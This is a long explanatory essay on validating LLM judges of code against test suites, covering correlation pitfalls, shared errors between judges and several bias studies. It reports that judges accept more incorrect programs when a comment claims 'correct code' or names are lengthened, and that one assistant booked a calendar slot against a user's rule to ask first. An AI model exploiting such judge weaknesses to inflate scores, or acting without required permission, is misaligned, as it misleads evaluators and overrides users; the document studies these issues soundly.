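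The patch study includes a version of this check. Gerek and colleagues ranked the fifteen systems by the average rubric score of their failing patches and compared this with the ranking by share of tasks resolved. Spearman's correlation was 0.968, and it was still 0.914 when they used only the 42 tasks that every system had failed. Every system scored zero on those tasks, so they can't contribute to differences in resolve rates. The judge's ranking and the tests' ranking therefore depended on different outputs, and luck in shared outputs can't explain the agreement. Luck was already an unlikely explanation, because the systems' resolve rates ranged from about 25% to 79%.

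Differences between conditions can also come from the judge alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes an evaluation in which four conditions did not truly differ. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with human scores, which many researchers would accept. Yet the raw judge scores showed a statistically significant difference between conditions. After a correction using 30 human ratings per condition, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). The judge's scores correlated well with human scores over individual outputs, but its errors did not cancel out in the averages.

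### Close pairs, common causes and tasks without tests

A judge can rank the wrong system first despite a high correlation, as with the six systems earlier. The correlation can be even higher in a larger group. If a judge ranking fifteen systems swapped first and second place, third and fourth, and so on, it would put seven pairs in the wrong order, yet Spearman's correlation would be 0.975, slightly higher than the 0.968 in the patch study.

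The correlation also doesn't show whether such reversals come from random mistakes or favoritism. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Kendall's tau for each judge was within the range that random mistakes would produce at that judge's error rate. With nine systems, consistent favoritism can produce the same values of tau, so this result isn't evidence that the mistakes were random.

A common cause can create a correlation too, as task difficulty does in pooled comparisons. Suppose a judge responds only to the length of a patch. If length correlates at 0.7 with the judge's score and at 0.6 with the pass rate, and nothing else connects the two, the score and the pass rate will correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Comparing only patches of similar length would reduce this to about zero. If a correlation remains after such a comparison, length doesn't fully explain it. A drop is harder to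 interpret, because a correct fix sometimes needs more lines than an incomplete one, so holding length constant also removes some real differences in quality.

Gerek and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a different common cause, resemblance to the official fix. The models that wrote and applied the rubrics may have seen the official fixes in training, and so may the systems that wrote the patches. The scores separated passing patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.872 when the passing patches resembled the official fix, and 0.763 when they didn't. Resemblance may therefore account for part of the agreement but not all of it, although the comparison can't rule out that a model memorized something about the task other than the wording of the fix.

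The ranking by failing patches is harder to interpret. Passing patches scored on average 0.480 higher than failing ones for the weakest system, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest. Perhaps the failing patches from strong systems are nearly correct. The test records partly support this, since the share of failing patches that passed at least some of the tests of new behavior was 3.8% for the weakest system and 29.8% for the strongest. However, the correlation was also 0.968 when the researchers used only patches that had passed none of those tests. For these patches, the test results don't show whether a patch was nearly correct or merely looked like the work of a strong system.

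The validation may not carry over to tasks where nobody can run the code, which is where a judge would be most useful. The official fixes in the patch study changed a median of seven lines in one file, and all of them were in Python projects with working tests. Projects without tests may also have vaguer requests and larger changes. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also gives reason for caution, reporting a correlation of only about 0.1 between LLM marks and combined human marks on physics essays. Comparing agreement across the kinds of task that do have tests can give some warning. If a judge does well on small bug fixes and badly on new features, there is little reason to trust it on a large redesign.

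But the essay result may not be due entirely to the judge. The human markers' rankings correlated with one another at only 0.054 on average, so the judge had almost no consistent order to reproduce.

### Why a correlation can be low

Noise weakens a correlation because it adds to the variance of the scores without adding to their covariance. This is called attenuation. If the noise in the two sets of scores is independent,

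observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of judge × reliability of oracle)

With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.63, or 0.635.

Even a deterministic oracle can have a reliability below 1, because a system's pass rate depends partly on which tasks happen to be sampled and which patches the system happens to generate. If true pass rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across systems, and each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points, the reliability is 225/(225 + 25), or 0.9.

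Researchers often use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) did this with psychological questionnaires. Correcting for noise in the human answers removed most of the language models' apparent exaggeration of the correlations between different scales.

The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. If someone underestimates the judge's reliability as 0.5 in the example above, the corrected correlation becomes 0.635/√0.45, or 0.95, and the judge looks nearly perfect. With an estimate of 0.4 it becomes 1.06, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of overcorrection with short questionnaires whose reliabilities were underestimated.

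The correction also goes wrong when the judge and the oracle score the same outputs, because a lucky set of patches raises both scores, so their noise is not independent. The split-task check avoids this, but it computes each score from only half the tasks. If all the noise shrinks as tasks are added, halving the tasks lowers the example's reliabilities from 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.54 and 0.82, and the expected correlation falls to 0.53. A split-task correlation of about 0.5 can thus be consistent with a true correlation of 0.8.

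Even a sound correction for noise estimates how well the judge would agree with the tests if the noise were averaged away. A person who relies on one score per patch gets the uncorrected agreement. In the patch study, repeated judgments had a reliability of 0.985, so judge sampling would lower a correlation by less than 1%, and most of the disagreement with the tests must have other causes.

One such cause is restricted range. A judge may easily tell a system that solves 20% of tasks from one that solves 80%, and still struggle to rank five systems between 70% and 75%. If r is the correlation over the full range of systems, and u is the standard deviation of the oracle's results in the narrower group divided by that in the full group, the correlation in the narrower group is

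r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

provided that the judge's scores follow the same straight line with the same scatter in both groups. With r = 0.8 and half the spread, r′ is 0.4/√0.52, or 0.55. The judge makes errors of the same size as before, but they are larger compared with the differences it has to detect. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), for example, an LLM judge and 16 human experts both gave scores close to the maximum, which left little variation to rank.

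It is therefore worth reporting the spread of the oracle's results beside every correlation.

### When the judge and the oracle measure different things

A correlation can also be low because the judge is answering a different question. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), in *DevBench*, tested nine models on 1,800 code-completion tasks in six programming languages. Hidden tests checked whether each completion worked. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, separately scored its relevance and helpfulness, for a total of up to 10 points. These are the six models with the highest pass rates:

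| Model | Completions passing the tests | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.6% | about 6.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 |

Across all nine models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.45. Two unrelated rankings of nine items would have a correlation of 0.45 or higher about one time in nine. Kumarappan and colleagues regard the divergence as expected, because a completion can be useful to a programmer and still fail a hidden test. The judge's scores also agreed well with human ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the average of three raters on 450 completions.

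Different targets can't be the whole explanation, though. In C#, Mistral Medium 3.5 passed 0.0% of the tests but received a judge score of 9.26. Its completions had an average similarity of 0.00 to the reference solutions, on a measure that counts shared pieces of text, and none began with the right line. They were probably empty or garbled, and so unlikely to have been helpful. Either the judge scored different text from the text that was tested, or its scores did not measure helpfulness.

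DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are also strange because it passed about 45% of the tests in both languages, but its judge scores were 9.70 for C++ and 5.42 for JavaScript. One should read some of the outputs on which the judge and the oracle disagree most before attributing a low correlation to a difference in what they measure.

Comparing the oracle with individual criteria instead of the total also helps. Kumarappan and colleagues looked at the 50 completions on which the judge and the human raters differed by more than two points. In 19 of them, the judge had overrated plausible code with a subtle logical error, which tests could check for. In another 13, it had marked down accurate comments for leaving out optional documentation tags, a judging error that a test suite would never expose.

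### Qualities that the oracle cannot see

A correlation with an oracle doesn't test a judge on the qualities that no oracle can check, which are the ones people most want a judge for. For example, the patch study's AUROC doesn't depend on how the judge ranks passing patches against one another, so it is no evidence that the judge can tell a clean, maintainable fix from an ugly one that also passes.

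*Diffs vs. Whole Files* (Andrejev, 2026) uses a judge in this situation. Andrejev trained two small models to edit code in Dart, a language for building apps. Each model had one version that rewrote the whole file and one that made a series of small edits. Of the rewritten files, 80% and 90% passed static analysis, compared with 35% and 50% of the edited ones. Andrejev then selected tasks on which both versions had passed and had GPT-4.1 rate the results from 1 to 5 on three qualities. The rewritten files scored higher on all three. For the smaller model, code quality averaged 4.46 for rewritten files and 3.96 for edited ones.

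Andrejev describes this as independent confirmation of a real difference in quality. The judge wasn't told which version had produced a file or whether it had passed, which removes some obvious sources of error. But the oracle does not distinguish between the files in this comparison, so the result depends entirely on the judge, and Andrejev did not check its ratings against human ones. Tests of the apps' behavior could have checked whether the files did what the task asked, but not the quality of their code.

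Psychologists have long faced the same problem, since nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods. Different measures of one trait should agree (convergent evidence), and they should agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant evidence). A judge's readability ratings should therefore correlate with other measures related to readability and should not change when only unrelated traits change.

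Suppose a judge rates many programs for correctness and readability. Tests measure correctness separately, and a quiz measures how well programmers understand each program after reading it. These correlations are invented:

| | Judge's correctness rating | Judge's readability rating | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's readability rating | 0.80 | | |
| Test pass rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | |
| Quiz score | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

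The judge's two ratings seem to reflect a single general assessment of each program. They correlate at 0.80, although the tests and the quiz correlate at only 0.20, which means correctness and readability are only weakly related in these programs. The readability rating also follows the pass rate almost as closely as it follows the quiz. It should therefore carry little weight as a separate result, even though the convergent correlations, 0.60 and 0.55, look respectable.

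Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, found signs of this in a real evaluation of assistants that start work before the user asks. LLM judges rated how much a user would trust the assistants, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with a score for how well the assistants did their tasks. Claude Opus 5 received 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for technical competence, although it respected the user's wishes about when to ask for permission only 52.4% of the time.

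People reacted differently. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to always get confirmation before changing the calendar, and the assistant later books a suitable slot without asking. Among 30 participants, this kind of overreach lowered trust by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale compared with respectful behavior, even though the work was correct. The judges' ratings therefore seem to depend too much on competence and too little on respect for the user's wishes.

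The evidence isn't conclusive. Competence is a legitimate part of trust, so the two should correlate somewhat. LLM judges also supplied part of the task score, and Campbell and Fiske warned that a shared method can make different traits look related. The participants rated written scenarios, not the runs the judges scored.

A more direct discriminant test for code is to change one trait and see which ratings change. Replacing every variable name with a meaningless one should lower the readability rating but leave the correctness rating unchanged. Passing such tests is evidence that the readability rating responds to readability, which a correlation with a test suite can't provide. It doesn't make the judge a definitive measure of readability.

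### Why a second LLM judge is no substitute

A second LLM judge from a different company might seem independent enough to fill the gap. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this idea in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using unusually different judges. One was Jev, a classifier-like model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The other three were ordinary LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All four applied the same criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

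The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings, 84 in all. Of the three LLM judges' 252 verdicts on these cases, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced about 50.3%. With a second classifier-like model, Perplexity's Decider, the rate was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% for independent errors. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

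Some of these errors may not be real mistakes, because the judges were scored against human ratings, and most of Jev's confident errors were on cases where the human raters had disagreed among themselves. Confident errors are also likely to be the ones that other judges share. But when Rao and Callison-Burch included all of Jev's errors, the other judges still repeated them more often than they would have if their errors were independent, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets. On every set, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters.

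*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two small, older models used as judges. Their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.275 and 0.340, and with each other at 0.531. If the human ratings were accurate and the judges' errors were independent, the judges' scores should correlate with each other at about 0.09 (0.275 × 0.340). Noise in the human ratings could raise the expected correlation, but by the attenuation formula, their reliability would have to be as low as 0.18 to explain the whole difference. Both judges' scores probably reflect something that the human ratings do not, such as a preference for the same style.

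Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can achieve. If each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation c, the error variance of the average of k judges is

σ²(c + (1 − c)/k)

Averaging five judges with independent errors shrinks the typical error by 55%. If their errors are correlated at c = 0.8, it shrinks by only 8%, and even an unlimited number of such judges would reduce it by 11%. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found this contrast in practice, where averaging more human raters brought their scores much closer to the opinion of the wider group, while averaging more LLM judges helped only modestly.

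A second judge is more useful when it disagrees with the first. If two judges give opposite verdicts on the same yes-or-no criterion, one of them must be wrong, so a person can check that case first. When they agree, they may both be making the same mistake.

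## Testing for judge bias where the oracle's answer is known

Comparing two judges won't expose a bias they share, but comparing either one with a deterministic oracle can. One way is to compare the judge's scores across systems for outputs that got the same verdict from the oracle. Another is to change how an output looks without changing its behavior, and a third is to give the judge pairs of outputs whose correct order is known.

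Repeated runs don't remove a stable bias, as explained earlier, and a high correlation doesn't rule one out. The average judge score of a system can be written as

mean score = true quality + offset + noise

where the offset is the judge's bias for or against that system's outputs. If the offsets are unrelated to quality, and enough runs and tasks have made the noise negligible, the correlation between mean scores and true quality across systems is

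√(variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of offsets))

With standard deviations of 0.15 for quality and 0.05 for the offsets, the correlation is √(0.0225/0.025), or 0.95. The difference between two offsets has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or 0.071. If the offsets are normally distributed, the judge will score the worse system higher in about 39% of pairs whose true quality differs by 0.02, and it will make the same errors every time someone repeats the evaluation.

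### Comparing systems on their failures

Tests give every failing patch the same verdict. If a judge's scores depended only on that verdict, failing patches from different systems would have about the same average score. In the patch study, those averages instead ranked the systems almost as resolve rates did (a correlation of 0.968), even among the 2,999 of 3,606 failing patches that passed none of the tests of new behavior. Differences in which tasks each system failed don't explain this, because the correlation was still 0.950 when Gerek and colleagues compared only failing patches for the same task.

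The gap in average score between passing and failing patches narrowed from 0.480 for the weakest system to 0.062 for the strongest, mostly because the stronger systems' failing patches scored higher. Passing patches averaged between 0.766 and 0.884 for every system, so failing patches must have averaged at most about 0.40 for the weakest system and at least about 0.70 for the strongest.

One explanation is that stronger systems' failed patches are closer to correct. A weak system may edit the wrong file, while a strong one may fix the reported case but miss a related one. Patches that passed some of the tests of new behavior, which were more common among strong systems, did score higher, averaging 0.719 compared with 0.474 for patches that passed none. Even a patch that passes none of these tests may be nearly right, because some tasks have only one such test, which leaves no room for partial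 success, and a few tests reject correct patches.

The other explanation is that the judge rewards code that looks competent. A strong model may choose sensible names and follow the project's conventions even when its fix doesn't work. The small differences among passing patches don't rule this out, because a patch that already meets nearly every criterion can't score much higher.

Both explanations predict the same ranking, so the ranking isn't evidence for one over the other. Gerek and colleagues suggest having people rank the patches for each task by how close each patch is to a finished solution, which would help. Another approach is to look for systems whose style doesn't match their ability, such as a weak system that writes polished code.

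### Faros AI's audit of its own judge

Faros AI's *The effort halo* describes a search for such cases. The vendor, which also produced the patch study, was auditing the judge in its own product. The audit began with seven models' attempts at 217 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that asked for new features. Average scores for failed patches ranged from 0.68 for Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 to 0.87 for Gemini Flash 3.

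A model that solved 16% of the tasks had a higher average judge score than one that solved 33%. When Faros AI kept only patches that had passed no tests, the weaker model still had the highest average of the seven models (0.86), even though people who read the failed patches thought the stronger model's were closer to valid solutions. If the scores reflected only closeness to a solution, the stronger model should have scored higher.

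However, the two averages cover different tasks. For example, a judge might give every failure on an easy task 0.9 and every failure on a hard task 0.5. A system that fails only the hard task then averages 0.5, while a weaker system that fails both averages 0.7, even if the judge has no bias towards its style. The same-task comparison in the patch study avoids this problem, but Faros AI does not report one for the audit. Some of the "failures" may also be correct, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

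Faros AI then compared patches for SWE-bench Verified that came from the same base model running in different software. The failed patches had these average scores:

| Software around the model | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Tools | 0.62 | – |
| SWE-agent | 0.47 | 0.40 |

For both models, the scores differed by 0.21 between Agentless and SWE-agent. Faros AI attributes the difference to coding style, reasoning that the model's capability is the same in each case. But the software can affect which files the model reads, whether it can run tests and how many attempts it can choose from. Any of these can bring a failed patch closer to working, so the comparison doesn't fully separate style from ability.

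The audit's most persuasive result comes from four current systems that each solved between 58% and 68% of the selected tasks. Among patches that passed no tests, their average scores differed by up to 0.10. The system with the highest average had solved 60% of the tasks, and the one with the lowest had solved 66%. Systems with such similar solve rates probably don't differ much in how close their failed patches come to working, although four systems are a small sample.

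These findings are compatible with the 0.968 in the patch study, where the systems differed so widely in ability that the differences could easily outweigh the offsets, as in the formula above. Faros AI's earlier check also found a rank correlation of 0.94 between scores on failed patches and true capability. The offsets matter mainly when comparing systems of similar ability. They matter less when choosing among several patches from one system, because those patches all have roughly the same offset.

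### Comparing passing outputs as well

The comparison should also include passing outputs, because closeness to a solution can't explain a difference among outputs that all work. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the necessary figures for hardware code, which describes a chip's circuits. Four models each wrote five designs for each of 78 tasks, and the benchmark's tests determined which were correct. The models' pass rates were nearly the same, between 55.9% and 59.7%.

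The same four models then judged the designs without running them. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, accepted designs at different rates depending on which model had written them. For each of these two, the acceptance rates for the most and least accepted models differed by 33 percentage points. The table splits their verdicts by whether the design was correct.

| Author of the design | Gemini judge, wrong designs accepted | Gemini judge, correct designs accepted | GPT judge, wrong designs accepted | GPT judge, correct designs accepted |
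|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.9% | 78.3% | 37.1% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.4% | 68.3% | 26.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.1% | 61.8% | 11.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 10.5% | 49.5% | 8.1% | 39.9% |

Both judges accepted GPT-OSS's designs most often and Qwen's least often, whether or not the designs worked. This is better evidence of bias than a difference among failed designs alone. The Gemini judge was more lenient towards GPT-OSS's designs than towards Gemini's, so the bias isn't simply a preference for a judge's own work. The models may have succeeded on somewhat different tasks, which could account for part of the difference.

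The other two judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 3 Coder, accepted wrong designs at rates that varied by less than five points between authors, but they rejected nearly everything and so had little opportunity to show favoritism. Alvanaki and colleagues found that they accepted only 13.9% and 6.1% of the correct designs. All four judges are models from 2025.

A single bias figure that combines passing and failing outputs can be misleading. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge functions written by the same models and by people. They measured bias as the share of functions the judge accepted minus the share that passed the tests. For GPT-4-turbo on Java, bias was between +0.19 and +0.41 for functions written by models and −0.47 for those written by people. They concluded that the judges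 underrate human code.

The human-written functions were the benchmark's own solutions, and the researchers had removed any that failed the tests, so a judge could underrate them but not overrate them. Across all authors, GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. If those rates had been the same for every author, its bias figure would have been −0.28 for human code and +0.27 for a model whose functions passed the tests 30% of the time.

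Comparing only correct functions is fairer. GPT-4-turbo accepted 53% of the human-written ones, compared with an average of 72% for all correct functions, so some of the apparent bias remains. Part of this difference may again come from the tasks, because every task had a human solution, while the models' correct functions covered only the tasks they could solve.

### Changing how code looks but not what it does

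Comparisons between systems always leave some doubt about whether their outputs were equally good. Editing a single output avoids this. The tester changes something that shouldn't matter, reruns the oracle to confirm that the result is the same, and has the judge score both versions. The judge should also score some unedited outputs twice, to show how much of the difference is noise.

Moon and colleagues, whose "correct code" comment came up earlier, tested six edits of this kind. They collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages, all submitted by people to beginners' programming contests, and removed all existing comments. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of incorrect Python programs that each judge accepted.

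| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment saying "correct code" | +12.1 | +11.7 | +15.4 | +25.4 |
| Comment crediting an expert | +2.3 | +3.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | +7.7 | +11.7 | +11.7 | +1.6 |
| One unused function | −4.1 | +6.7 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Comment crediting a beginner | −7.9 | −4.3 | −6.1 | −1.4 |
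| Comments that misdescribe the task | −19.4 | −13.0 | −4.8 | −9.5 |

The effect of random variable names is surprising, since most programmers would find them harder to read. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made the judge slightly stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Adding enough unused functions had a similar effect. With eight added to each program, the judge accepted about 53% of the incorrect programs, up from 36.5%.

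Overall accuracy can hide these effects. With the "correct code" comment, GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose by 7.5 percentage points for correct Python programs and 12.1 points for incorrect ones. Its average accuracy over the two groups fell by only 2.3 points, from 73.9% to 71.6%, because the extra correct acceptances offset most of the extra wrong ones. Anyone testing for bias should therefore report the change in acceptance rate separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

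Even when the prompt told the judge to write test cases before deciding, the comment still raised Gemini's acceptance of incorrect programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 under the original prompt. The new prompt also lowered the judge's average accuracy on unedited programs from 71.6% to about 67%.

The judges in this study only had to decide whether a program was correct. With a broader rubric, some of the edits should change the score, because a comment that misdescribes the task makes code harder to maintain and random names make it harder to read. The test is fair only for criteria that the edit doesn't affect.

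Faros AI ran similar experiments on its rubric-based judge, using failed patches, but found no statistically significant change in the average score. Adding neutral comments changed it by about −0.009, adding comments that praised the patch by +0.003, and removing the original comments by −0.006.

Faros AI had a model add about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches, and checked that the faulty logic was unchanged. The average judge score fell by 0.05. Similar edits lowered it by 0.07 for TypeScript and JavaScript patches and by 0.03 for Go. Scores for a control group of unchanged patches stayed almost the same.

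The drop may not be a bias, because most of it came from criteria about staying within the scope of the task, and nobody had asked for the extra logging. But it shows how misleading a correlation between systems can be. Before these experiments, Faros AI had found that models with unexpectedly high scores tended to use more logging (a correlation of +0.71), more error handling (+0.54) and more comments (+0.50). Someone who saw only these correlations would have concluded that the features raised the scores.

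At least two things could explain why comments affected Moon's judges but not Faros AI's. Moon's judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may be harder to fool. The judges also answered different questions. A judge deciding whether a whole program is correct may give some weight to a comment saying it is, but that comment is irrelevant to a specific criterion such as "changes the default in the settings file". Running both kinds of prompt on the same judge and code would help separate the two explanations.

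Faros AI ruled out comments, logging and error handling, and concludes that its judge responds to the overall structure of the code, such as how a model divides up a problem. It admits that it inferred this by elimination. A more direct test would have one model rewrite another's patches in its own style, use tests to confirm that the behavior had not changed, and compare the scores. If the rewritten patches scored like the rewriting model's own work, style would be the likely cause.

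### Adding a bug and making a harmless edit

A judge that ignores every edit, even one that breaks the code, would get a perfect score on the tests above, so it is best to pair each harmless edit with a harmful one. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had both accepted and made two new versions of each. One was a mutant, with a small automatic change meant to introduce a bug. The other behaved the same as the original but was written differently, for example with a while loop in place of a for loop or with two independent statements swapped.

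Both judges rejected at least 88% of the mutants, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java versions and 36% of the harmless Python ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half. Much of their success with mutants could therefore have come from a general tendency to reject edited code rather than an ability to find bugs.

Some of those rejections may be noise. The researchers chose functions that both judges had accepted once, and a noisy judge might reject an identical copy the second time. Judging the originals again would have measured how often this happens. Running the tests on every mutant is also worthwhile, since a random change sometimes leaves a program's behavior intact.

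In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) used the same design with four newer judges. They inserted single defects into programs that a contest's grading system had accepted, and made harmless edits as controls. They also had the judges estimate whether 517 real contest attempts would be accepted.

| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on real attempts | 0.699 | 0.769 |
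| Detection of inserted defects | 0.838 | 0.751 |

Gemini appears better than Claude on real attempts, although Amin and colleagues regard them as indistinguishable there because their 95% intervals overlap. Claude was clearly better on inserted defects. The two tests measure different skills, since many real attempts fail for obvious reasons, while an inserted defect is a small fault in an otherwise correct program. A judge that chooses among nearly correct patches must be good at finding such faults, and a high AUROC on a mixed set of outputs doesn't guarantee that it is.

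### Pairs from real attempts

Inserted bugs may not resemble the mistakes models make. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 5,352 pairs built from models' own answers to contest problems. In the code-writing and code-repair pairs, one program passed all the tests and the other failed at least one. In a smaller group, each pair contained one correct and one incorrect test case. The judge had to pick the better answer, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

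Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the 26 judges, averaging 82.1%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 79.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason at length before answering, scored only 59.1%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges would probably do better.

Jiang and colleagues showed every pair twice, with the correct answer first and then second, because many judges prefer one position. For some judges, accuracy differed by up to 14 points between the two orders. A judge that is right 63% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 77% when it comes second has an average accuracy of 70%, but it chooses the first answer in only (63% + 23%)/2, or 43%, of cases. Averaging over both orders balances out this preference. If the correct answer always came in the same position, the preference would raise or lower the judge's measured accuracy.

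Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the programs. In one comparison of twelve judges, accuracy averaged 79.5% on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on code by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style may influence the judges. But both programs in a pair came from the same model, so a preference for one model's style could not have favored one program over the other. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that Gemini's mistakes were subtler.

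A test for favoritism uses pairs of programs from two different systems. In half of the pairs, only system A's program is correct, and in the other half, only system B's is. If the judge is right on 85% of the pairs where A is correct and 70% of those where B is correct, it probably favors A. Using the same tasks in both halves makes that conclusion more convincing, although one system's errors could still be easier to spot.

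Removing all comments before judging is one way to try to prevent bias, but it can also remove useful information. In *CodeJudgeBench*, it lowered the judges' average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, while giving them the model's whole reply, including its explanation, raised it to 71.4%. In the ACL version of the study, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added surface edits and found that every judge was sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

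### Several levels of quality

A pass/fail oracle supplies only two levels of quality, but researchers can create more by damaging an output step by step. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts*, did this at IBM with COBOL, an old language that many large companies still rely on. For each input they produced a good, a medium and a poor output. They made the lower levels in different ways for different tasks:

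- For translating COBOL into Java, they used smaller and smaller models.
- For summaries of programs, they used a method of generating text that increasingly favors unlikely words.
- For writing COBOL, they had a model insert two errors, such as a misspelled command, and then change half of the names in the code.

A judge's alignment score is the share of the three pairs in which it gives the better output a strictly higher score. If it scores the three outputs 6, 6 and 3, it gets two of three pairs right, so its alignment is 0.67. Ties count as errors, so a judge that gives every output the same score gets 0. A judge that picks whole numbers from 1 to 7 at random gets about 0.43 on average, because it ties one pair in seven and gets half of the others right.

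This design lets researchers adjust the difficulty. Fandina and colleagues tested twelve judges, made from six models with two prompts each. Summaries with large quality differences were enough to eliminate four judges, but the rest had similar scores. The researchers then tested the best three judges on summaries with smaller differences. Their scores fell, and the researchers used the mistakes this revealed to improve the prompts. Across the project, they report raising alignment from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some tasks.

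The weak point is how they confirmed the expected order. They had other LLM judges score all the outputs and kept only the sets of three that these judges did not rank in the wrong order. This left 147 of 285 sets for summaries, 174 of 241 for translations and 234 of 300 for generated programs. Llama 3 405B and Mistral Medium did the filtering and were also among the six models tested. Judges built on them had an advantage, because the filter had already removed many of the cases those models would get wrong.

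A deterministic oracle could replace part of this filter. A compiler would catch the misspelled commands without favoring any judge. It could not rank two programs that both fail to compile, but a test suite could help rank programs if the researchers inserted only faults that still let them run. They could add one fault at a time and check that each version fails more tests than the one before.

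### Results for current models

Most of the judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three current judges in November 2026. Two of the authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software has a model review each change before developers accept it. The study used 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Stronger tests, followed by a manual recheck of every label, showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

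The reviewers had much more to work with than the judge in the patch study. They could read the whole repository, run commands and write their own tests, but they had no access to the tests behind the labels. Each model reviewed every patch at three settings for how much work it does before answering. The shares of wrong patches that they accepted at the lowest and highest of these settings were as follows:

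| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Over all 810 reviews, the models accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 cases (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%), so they erred mostly toward accepting patches. The patches were unusually hard to judge because each had already passed one set of tests. The models would probably accept a smaller share of ordinary wrong patches.

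The labels are also open to dispute. Shen and colleagues found that for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the stronger tests may demand something the issue does not require, so accepting those patches may have been reasonable. Without these patches, the study no longer supports the conclusion that high effort reduces wrong acceptances.

A judge can apply the same lenient standard to every system and still favor some of them. If strong systems' failures look plausible more often, the judge will accept more of them, which would produce the pattern that Gerek and colleagues found among failing patches. Checking this requires acceptance rates for each system's wrong patches. Shen and colleagues' sample is too small for that because they limited each agent to a tenth of the patches in each group, or at most six of the wrong ones.

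## Resolving disagreements and using the scores

When a judge gives a high score to a patch that fails its tests, the judge may be wrong, the tests may be wrong, or both may be right because they measure different things. An agreement rate treats all three cases as judge errors, so someone has to read the patches to tell them apart.

Gerek and colleagues counted the most obvious disagreements among their 7,291 scored patches. Passing patches averaged 0.836 and failing ones 0.513. Of the 3,606 failing patches, 645 (17.9%) scored at or above the passing average. Of the 3,685 passing patches, 289 (7.8%) scored at or below the failing average. These two groups total 934 patches, or about one in eight.

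These cutoffs are the same for every task, although each task has its own rubric. A failing patch with a score of 0.85 counts as a disagreement even if the judge ranked the patches correctly by giving every passing patch for that task 0.95. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with tasks where a failing patch scored well above a passing one. Tasks that every system failed have no such pairs, so it makes sense to read their highest-scoring failures instead.

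### Sorting the disagreements

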